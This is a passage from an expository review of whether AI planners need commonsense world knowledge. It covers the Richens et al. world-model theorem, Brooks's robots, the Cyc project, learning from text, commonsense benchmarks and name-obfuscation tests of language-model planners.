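To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues tested the original models on two basic tasks. None of the models ever wrote down the correct resulting position when given a starting position and up to five legal moves. When they had to choose the better of two moves, the highest score was 53.7%, barely above chance. The researchers concluded that the models had seen too little chess in their original training, and that rewards alone could not make up for this. These were small models from 2024, so the result does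 not set a limit for today's far stronger ones, but it shows that a model can learn to write what looks like strategic reasoning without the knowledge needed to reason well.

The experiments therefore support only limited transfer. Working through cases and keeping track of a changing situation seem to carry over from games to problems that state everything the solver needs. Judging which position, hand or offer is good carries over much less. Creus Castanyer and colleagues mention an earlier result that comes closest to an errand, in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance in WebShop, a simulated online store. But the store's designers had already defined what a shopper could do.

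## Can it be proved that a general planner must know its world?

Experiments with games show what particular models learned, but they can't show what every good planner must have, so researchers have looked for a proof. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem is weaker than the slogan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator can count as a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense even if it does the same thing in every situation.

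Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment, its choices contain enough information to work out how that environment responds to actions.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A table of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment, and Richens and colleagues count any approximation of this table with a bounded error as a world model. They also assume that the agent always sees the complete state and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

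A goal is a chain of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A compound goal offers a choice of chains, and its depth is the depth of the longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem allows for an imperfect agent. It uses a failure rate, δ, to limit the agent's regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would catch a flight 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must catch it at least 72% of the time.

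The theorem applies to any such agent, however it works inside and however it learned, as long as it doesn't choose its actions at random. If *P* is one of the true probabilities in the table and *P̂* is the estimate that an observer can compute from the agent's choices, then:

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose that turning the key in a cold car starts the engine 90% of the time. An observer who does not know this figure can get it from the agent by setting a compound goal with two alternatives:

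- Switch on the radio, then turn the key in the cold car ten times. The engine must start at most *k* times.
- Switch on the wipers, then turn the key in the cold car ten times. The engine must start more than *k* times.

Between attempts, the agent has to return the car to its cold state, which is possible because every state is reachable. The radio and the wipers only show which alternative the agent has chosen. The agent can't influence how often the engine starts, so it can only bet on the more likely result.

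The observer sets this goal repeatedly, raising *k* from 0. When *k* is 8, the engine has a 74% chance of starting more than eight times, so a good agent switches on the wipers. When *k* is 9, the engine must start all ten times to satisfy the second alternative. The chance of that is 35%, so the agent switches on the radio. Because the agent's choice changes at 9, the observer estimates the engine's chance of starting as 9 out of 10, or 0.9.

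An agent with a δ of 0.1 has to make the same choices, because the worse bet is never at least 90% as good as the better one. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could still choose the wipers when *k* is 9, since 35% is more than half of 65%. The observer would then see the preference change at 10 and estimate that the car always starts.

By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can fill in the whole table without looking inside the agent.

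### Longer goals, tighter bounds

A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because the radio or wipers add one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. When the true probability is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the formula simplifies to √(0.2 / (*n* − 1)).

| Attempts | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if it has some success with very long goals. With a δ of 0.9, the error is at most 0.10 once the depth reaches 181.

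At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no guarantee is possible for an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If turning the key is the action most likely to start the engine, the agent should turn it whether that works 90% of the time or 20%.

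The theorem also allows ignorance of rare events. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, such as the engine failing because of a potato in the tailpipe. At a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.003, three times that probability. An agent could therefore treat this failure as impossible and still meet the theorem's competence requirement.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and estimated the table from the agents' choices alone. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked. However, these agents learned an explicit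 model and planned with it, so the experiment tests whether the method can extract a model but not whether one develops in an agent built without it.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could make every either-or choice by tossing a coin and still be good enough, and its choices would reveal nothing.

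Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, ten attempts can succeed or fail in 1,024 possible orders, and the compound goal has a separate chain for each. The new proof needs only two chains at a time, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. This partly answers the objection in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) that the original class of goals is unnatural. But the simpler goals still include outcomes nobody running an errand would want, such as a car failing five times in a row. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work, but no one has yet proved the result for a realistic set of errands.

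The theorem also extends to hidden states, and Cifuentes shows that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. After the first bet, it can act at random until it happens to have made all the attempts. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in such an environment would not need to know anything about it. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, as it does for a traveller with a plane to catch.

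Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden information by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. The agent only has to do well on average, which suits real agents that fail at some goals. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they look the same now but call for opposite, confident bets. For example, a closed suitcase looks the same whether or not the traveller packed the passport. An agent with the same memory in both cases will bet wrongly in one of them.

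### A chess player would need only chess

The theorem supports part of the claim about common sense. An agent that can achieve many goals must have knowledge, but only of the environment in which it can achieve them.

Suppose a chess player could steer the game towards any position someone named. Ordinary chess breaks one of the assumptions, because captured pieces don't return, so suppose also that a new game starts whenever one ends, and that the opponent has fixed habits and occasionally plays every legal move. The player would then have to know the rules and the opponent's habits, but it could know nothing about cars. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

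AlphaZero is more specialised than this imaginary player, because its only goal is to win. Harwood and colleagues calculated that the best policy for a single goal reveals *n* log₂ *m* bits about an environment to an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. Here *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions, and the formula follows because the policy picks one of *m* actions in each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits. The full table has 1,900 independent probabilities, so a policy for one goal reveals very little of it.

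Some readers have taken the theorem more broadly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That summary is fair only if "world" means the environment in which the agent is general.

To conclude from this that a general planner needs commonsense knowledge, we must also assume that everyday goals cross many domains. The trip to the airport is good evidence for this assumption, since it involves cars, suitcases, check-in desks and neighbours. If the assumption holds, an agent that could handle any errand would need information about all of these. But the assumption is an observation about everyday life, and no theorem proves it.

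Two other results concern agents that act in more than one environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. A driver on an empty road should keep left in Britain and right in France, even if the two roads look identical. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that performs close enough to the best possible in both environments must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. But the environments in their setting share the same states and actions and differ only in where the agent starts and what its actions lead to, so they are much more alike than chess and an airport.

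*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of causes. Such a model contains more than the table of probabilities, which may record that a battery warning light and a weak battery go together without recording which causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged car without knowing which is the cause, but if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know that the battery is still weak. Everyday life is full of such changes, so errands probably require more knowledge than the theorem about goals implies.

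These results are still hard to apply to errands, because the main proof depends on repeated attempts and many everyday mistakes are irreversible. For example, an observer could not ask a medical planner to let a patient die in at most three of ten attempts, because a patient who died could not be revived for the next attempt. The method therefore cannot establish what an agent must know about irreversible outcomes, where common sense matters most. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to make general competence harder, but they have not proved it.

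The theorem also takes the list of states and actions as given. If the list includes the car but not its battery, the agent needs to know only how often the car starts overall, not that the headlights were on all night. Many of the programs in earlier sections failed at deciding what belongs on the list.

The proof also does not require the agent to have acquired its information by itself. A classical planner with a complete PDDL file would count as an agent here, and its knowledge would be in the file. So the theorem supports the view that the whole system must contain the knowledge once it acts alone, but does not settle whether a person may write that knowledge down first. It also recovers only facts about what actions do, so it does not support the separate claim about strategy knowledge.

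### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several processes in parallel, and each process connected perception directly to action, without a central model of the office. When researchers build intelligence up in small steps this way, Brooks argued, "reliance on representation disappears". The argument is often summed up in the saying that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can see a chair in its way does not need a map with the chair on it.

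Later work gives this view considerable support. Engineers have trained robot controllers, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2, that respond to images and instructions without an explicit model of what their actions will do. In Geffner's terms, these are learners rather than solvers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can generalise across a wide range of tasks.

The theorem answers the strongest version of Brooks's view, that an agent could become fully general without any knowledge of how the world works. The agent in the theorem sees the complete state at every step, but it still needs information about what will happen next. Looking at a parked car, for example, doesn't reveal how often it starts. Engineers can leave out a separate model, but if the agent becomes general enough, its policy will contain that information anyway. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is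 no "model-free path to general agents".

Brooks was also making an argument about design, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem doesn't require the information to be in one place or in a readable form, or require the agent to use it to plan. A large collection of reflexes would satisfy the theorem if it produced the right choices. Brooks may not have disagreed with this. A later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

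The result about one-step goals favours Brooks's robots. A robot that avoids furniture can mostly respond to what is in front of it, and it may never need accurate probabilities. Errands, however, take many steps, and the next errand may be unlike any before it. Harwood and colleagues' calculation suggests that a robot could still do a fixed round of errands with very partial knowledge. It would need to know much more to do any errand a stranger might request.

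## Can everyday knowledge be written down, or must it be learned?

The theorem about general agents leaves open how a system acquires knowledge of the world. For decades, the main plan was to have people write it down. The largest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Language models later learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone listing it.

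### Encoding what articles leave out

Davis (2016) recounts in *Evaluating CYC* that Lenat's team first planned to encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles. But an encyclopedia omits what every reader already knows, which was the knowledge Cyc needed. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*. People have to be awake to eat. Nobody can remember an event that hasn't happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

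To find such facts, the staff took random sentences and asked what a reader had to know to understand them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes one in which someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". The head must be the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then make the fact as general as they could (animals have heads) and add related facts, for example that a horse has only one head and keeps it for life.

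Generalising greatly reduced the number of rules Cyc needed. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, it would take on the order of a hundred million rules to state separately that each pair is distinct, such as that moose are not mice. The team instead gave Cyc the biologists' classification and one rule: two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

### One assertion at work

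Each entry, or assertion, is a formula in a logical language called CycL. In standard logical notation, "people love their children" looks like this:

```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

In words, whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y.

Suppose a user asks whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program first assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines stored statements two at a time. Daughters are children and people love their children, so this person loves their daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. After several more steps the program reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes. It can print the whole chain as its explanation.

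The answer is very likely but not certain, because some parents don't love their children. Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true by default and allow exceptions. When two lines of argument conflict, the program generally prefers the more specific one. For instance, teachers spend most of the day sitting or standing still, but gym teachers do not.

Other assertions hold only in certain circumstances. People can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts. During heart surgery the heart is visible, and in total darkness neither is. Lenat's team therefore placed every assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone is more or less healthy. Some contexts covered everyday activities, such as driving a car or shopping in a supermarket. Contexts also separate fiction from fact, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the *Star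 Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world.

### Two thousand years of work

By 1995, Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions, which had taken roughly 100 person-years. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, it had tens of millions of assertions and about 10,000 named contexts, and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates the total at about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or a little under $7 per assertion. Hiring more people did not speed up the work much, because larger teams were generally less productive.

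Finding the right assertions among so many was a problem too. General logical reasoning was far too slow, so the team wrote special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One works out in advance everything that follows from chains of locations, so it can confirm at once that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

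This partly answers Bar-Hillel's question about how a machine would pick out the dozen facts that matter. Cyc could do it quickly for the kinds of questions its makers had prepared for. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, its makers asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner.

### Why Cyc did not become a general service

Lenat had expected the first million assertions to be a critical mass that would let Cyc collect further knowledge by reading and by machine learning from the mid-1990s. He imagined word processors that would catch typos such as "wooden sock" for "wooden dock", and databases that would flag an employee whose hiring date came before their birth date.

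Cyc found customers for specialised uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in English, but only after developers had added new information to Cyc and built a new interface. In another medical project, Cyc searched for chains of causes that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, now offers products for hospital operations and supply chains.

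The US defence research agency DARPA reviewed the field in 2018, before starting a research programme on common sense. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, its programme manager, Gunning (2018), called Cyc impressive but concluded that it had not become a generally useful commonsense service. He mainly blamed the brittleness of symbolic logic. Cyc's sharply defined concepts never quite matched the looser ones people use, or questions in ordinary English. Developers had to adapt the general concepts to each application and found the whole system hard to understand.

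Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc was often too slow and that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. In 2023, people were still checking every new assertion by hand. One project cannot prove that common sense is impossible to write down, but after four decades of work, Cyc's shortcomings are hard to blame on a lack of effort. More assertions would have filled gaps in its knowledge but not fixed the mismatch that Gunning describes.

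### Volunteers and a program that reads the web

Other projects tried to collect the knowledge faster. ConceptNet grew out of a website where more than 15,000 volunteers contributed over a million English statements, which it stores as a network of concepts joined by labelled arrows. In an example from Communications of the ACM, an arrow labelled "causes" leads from "napping" to "energy". The format is easy to fill in, but this arrow leaves out how long a nap should be and when it might make someone miss a flight.

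NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, automatically extracted facts from web pages. Its makers gave it hundreds of categories and relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each, and set it running in January 2010. By 2018, it had collected 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score, and people online helped correct it. Gunning's example of such a belief is that the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup. The method has a weakness as a source of common sense, because people publish hockey results but seldom write that hockey players have heads.

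Gunning thought such methods could gather knowledge on a far larger scale than hand-coding, but that the results were ambiguous and inconsistent. They were rarely useful for more than looking up simple answers. He proposed two approaches: a system that learns about objects, places and other agents from experience, as a small child does, and one that learns from reading the web "like a research librarian".

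### Having the facts and using them

Even a perfect collection of everyday facts might not be enough. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as an ability to use everyday knowledge effectively in pursuing practical goals. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense wants the friend to apply what they already know to what they do next, not to say whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow.

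Brachman and Levesque call systems like Cyc "fact calculators". A user chooses the question and supplies the situation, and the program draws a conclusion that doesn't affect anything it does afterwards. Only the user has goals. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge Cyc's large library of reasoners, but argue that it lacks an overall design for deciding when to use which knowledge, when to try something else and when to give up.

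They also suggest that people need common sense when something unusual interrupts the routines that fill much of their day, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. People first use past experience to find a quick explanation or a sensible next step, and analyse the problem carefully only if that fails.

The objection is sound, and it resembles Dennett's remark about the walking encyclopedia. But the stored knowledge is still necessary, since nobody can apply a fact they don't have. Brachman and Levesque themselves expect the work on Cyc to be useful in a larger system.

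### Learning by predicting text

Language models acquire everyday knowledge in a way none of these projects planned. During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of words.

Suppose a model has to predict the next word in a story where someone leaves ice cream in a hot car for an hour and comes back to find that it has ... A model that gives "melted" a high probability does better than one that gives "melted" and "frozen" equal probability. The story never states that heat melts ice cream, but the next word depends on it, so training rewards the model for learning this regularity, along with anything else that helps prediction, such as grammar and clichés.

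Training a model to predict text resembles what Cyc's staff did by hand. They looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's knowledge, then wrote that knowledge down. A model learns from the same gaps automatically, in every document it is trained on, and nobody has to decide whether a fact is worth the $7 cost of recording it. It can therefore learn how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, or that hotel guests often leave chargers behind. No editor would prioritize such facts, and there are far too many for any team to write down.

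A language model's knowledge also isn't tied to fixed symbols, so a user can ask about a "lift", a "ride" or "someone to drop me off" without matching the name of a concept. This largely avoids the mismatch that held back Cyc. But developers can't inspect the facts behind a language model's answer. Cyc can list every assertion it used, whereas a language model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

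### What people do not write

Text is a distorted record of everyday life because people mostly write about what is worth mentioning. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. The text they examined mentioned people being murdered more often than people inhaling, so a program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would be badly wrong.

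Lenat and Marcus similarly point out that almost nobody writes that cats can breathe, because everyone knows it. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly. They suggested having Cyc generate millions or billions of such obvious statements to train language models.

Text can provide evidence for a fact without stating it. A model can infer that cats need air by combining what people write about cats with asthma, cats rescued from smoke and what animals need to survive, much as Cyc derives facts about horses from facts about animals. Reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious facts unstated, makes those facts harder to learn from text, but not impossible.

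The lack of exact physical detail is a more serious gap. Lenat and Marcus admit that it may be impossible, even in English, to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A recipe includes the step of folding in the egg whites, but not the angle of the spoon at each moment. This gap appeared in the *SIMPACT* experiments when the model had to choose where to push and grip without a simulator. Pictures and video can supply some of what text lacks, and many current models train on them too.

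Gunning thought this gap mattered for all of common sense. He cited evidence that human concepts rest on memories of seeing and moving. When asked whether an elephant fits through a doorway, for example, a person may briefly imagine it trying. A model can also answer that question from written descriptions of elephants and doors, but a robot moving a particular sofa through a particular door needs measurements.

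### What the question sets measure

Researchers have mostly tested everyday knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque helped to develop, is one of the best-known tests. It uses pairs of sentences like one in Lenat's 1995 article, in which the police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" refers to the police in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat believed that statistics could not resolve such cases, but by 2019 a language model trained on similar questions was getting about 90% of the challenge right. One researcher told Communications of the ACM that people had expected the test to require commonsense reasoning, but that it did not.

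Later tests showed the same pattern. HellaSwag, from 2019, asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. People choose correctly about 95.6% of the time, and OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. By 2025, the best models scored too close to the maximum on the older English tests for those tests to separate them. Global PIQA, released that year, asks practical questions in more than 100 languages, many of them about local food and customs. Google reported an average of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The Global PIQA paper had reported much lower scores in some languages with little written material, as one would expect if the knowledge comes from text.

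High scores are good evidence that a model has a lot of everyday knowledge, though some questions are easier than they look. In 2025, Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the scene descriptions in HellaSwag with meaningless filler. The models they tested still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time, so the wording of the endings alone often determined their choice.

Even a flawless question set is limited as a test of planning, because each question indicates which subject to think about. Someone planning a trip has to remember the passport without seeing it on a list of four possible oversights. Matt Turek of DARPA told Communications of the ACM that tasks requiring new answers are more informative than multiple choice, but such answers are hard to score in large numbers. Tests that leave out the crucial fact come closer to Brachman and Levesque's definition.

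### The first planners to use it

In 2022, researchers at Google built SayCan, a system that used a language model to choose a robot's actions. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking one up. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely that skill was to be the right next step, and a second network, trained on robot experience, estimated the chance that the robot could carry it out from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product.

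Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink, and no sponge is in sight:

| Skill | Useful next step | Robot can do it now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The robot would look for a sponge first. It would then score all the skills again, and continue until the model chose "done". In a mock kitchen, SayCan selected a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74% successfully. The language model supplied the knowledge that sponges help with spills, which no engineer had written into the robot. But SayCan chose each step without searching ahead, so it could commit to a step that caused trouble later.

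Zirui Zhao, Wee Sun Lee and David Hsu added that search in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (2023). Their planner worked in a simulated household where it could not see inside closed cupboards or other rooms. The language model supplied likely locations for objects, such as the fridge for milk, and suggested promising actions. A tree search much like AlphaZero's then tried out sequences of actions, using these suggestions the way AlphaZero uses its move probabilities. The combination did better than either the language model or the search alone.

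Zhao and colleagues also explained that a language model is more useful as a model of the world than as a direct source of actions when the world is simpler to describe than the right behaviour in it. Searching the model then takes less knowledge. If 1,000 cities each have direct flights to ten others, a model of the network needs 10,000 facts, while a traveller who relied on memorised advice about which flight to take first would need an entry for each of the 999,000 combinations of origin and destination. McCarthy had made the same point when he refused to give his machine a sentence for every drive in the county.

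These designs are now mostly of historical interest. Their language models were weak planners, so engineers added fixed lists of skills and separate search programs. Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to reason at length before they answer, and then to act, read the result and revise their plan. In robotics, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) still uses one model to plan the steps and another to turn them into movements, but both take instructions in ordinary language.

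When the same network holds the knowledge and does the planning, it is harder to tell how much each contributes to a good plan. Researchers can begin to separate the two with obfuscation tests, which replace the meaningful names in a planning problem with random strings.

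## Does everyday knowledge make language models better planners?

In an obfuscation test, the drive action from the airport problem might look like this:

```
(:action qxv7
  :parameters   (?a - k2 ?b - m9 ?c ?d - t4)
  :precondition (and (w8 ?a ?b) (r3 ?b ?c) (z5 ?c ?d))
  :effect       (and (r3 ?b ?d) (r3 ?a ?d)
                     (not (r3 ?b ?c)) (not (r3 ?a ?c))))
```

The action still has three preconditions and four effects, related in the same way as before. A classical planner never uses the meaning of a name, so it solves the disguised problem exactly as well as the original. A language model was trained on a lot of text about people, cars and roads, but none about `m9`. If it solves fewer problems when they are disguised, the original names must have been helping it.

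If planning itself depends on everyday knowledge, models should fail when a problem's meaningful names are removed. But if people need that knowledge mainly to write the problem down, a good planner should be able to solve a fully specified problem whatever names it uses.

### The early failures

From 2022 to 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on planning problems, using a benchmark it introduced in *PlanBench* (2022), and the models mostly failed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 small problems in Blocksworld, where the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved only one when the problems used misleading names and none when they used random names.

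In the misleading version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony", so the rule that a hand must be empty before it picks up a block becomes a rule that there must be harmony before anyone attacks an object. *PlanBench* concluded that the models' successes with ordinary names probably came from pattern matching, because real reasoning should still work when the names change. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained to plan that, when given the disguised rules, tended to ignore them and answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld.

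Results improved sharply in September 2024 with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. None of the ordinary language models they tested reached 5% on the misleading version. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in all three versions in about a quarter of a second each. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random ones.

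### A harder test

These problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used tasks with up to 477 blocks, and some of these tasks take more than 1,000 steps to solve. The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training.

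Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The program VAL then checked whether each plan obeyed the rules and reached the goal. For comparison, three classical planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

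| Planner | Solved with meaningful names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

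Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the tasks used meaningful names, and it still came within three tasks of the best planner when those names were replaced with random strings. Meaningful names helped every language model that solved any tasks, but they accounted for only a small part of the strongest model's success.

The loss from disguising names does not depend only on how strong a model is. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of tasks with meaningful names, but disguising the names reduced DeepSeek-R1's total by a percentage more than three times as large. Something about how developers train each model family must also matter. Within the GPT family, though, GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks, while GPT-5 solved 152.

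The language models needed much more computation than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks than for the originals, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). Familiar names therefore help partly by reducing the amount of reasoning needed, and a strong model can make up for their absence by reasoning for longer.

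*LeanPlan* (2026) used OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol on the same competition's domains, but to write the rules that estimate how far a state is from the goal. A classical planner then did the search, so these results cannot be used to extend the table to newer models.

### Did the model see through the disguise?

Replacing names with random strings leaves a domain's structure unchanged, so a reader who knows the domain may still recognise it. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains. For instance, it worked out that a grid in which an agent pushes things around must be Sokoban, a well-known puzzle about pushing boxes. It could then draw on whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training.

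| Domain | Best classical planner (of 45) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaningful names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Recognised in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
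| Miconic (an elevator carries passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collect samples) | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |

When the tasks were disguised, the model lost a net seven of 104 tasks in the domains it recognised and a net seven of 141 in the others. If its success on disguised tasks had depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost far more in the domains it did not recognise. In Transport it even did better with random strings, and differences of a few tasks may be chance when a model has only one attempt at each. The model may also have recognised a domain without saying so in its reasoning. Even so, these results make it unlikely that the model was mostly remembering.

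The table also shows where language models have an advantage over classical planners. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times, and worst in Rovers. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed a familiar recipe of first putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This recipe can waste moves, but it always works and avoids most of the search. A classical planner has to search without such a recipe unless someone supplies one. So knowing how to solve a kind of problem can still help after the problem has been fully formalized, even though it isn't strictly necessary.

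In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on a more thoroughly disguised Blocksworld, rewritten as a puzzle about a network of points and arrows. The table became a fixed "root" point, each block another point, and the hand a "transfer" point that could hold one item. The instructions did not mention towers, so the model had no hint that it must remove whatever lies on top of a block before moving it.

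With ordinary blocks, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some problems that required collecting and stacking more than 100 blocks from different towers. It also found shortest plans for the network version, but began to fail occasionally at around 90 blocks and consistently after 150. The researchers point out that network puzzles are much rarer in training data, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference. The main tests also suited a simple procedure, because each tower contained at most one block that the model needed. When the researchers put two in each tower, the model's plans became about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

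### What the names contribute

Names might help a model in at least two ways. They might supply facts the model needs, or just make it easier to keep track of facts the problem already states.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and changed a quarter of the names at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the problems with all the original names, 47.5% with half of them, and 40% with none. As more names changed, the model wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state, though it never declined to answer. It was applying the rules less reliably, not missing facts, since the prompt always included the rules for each action.

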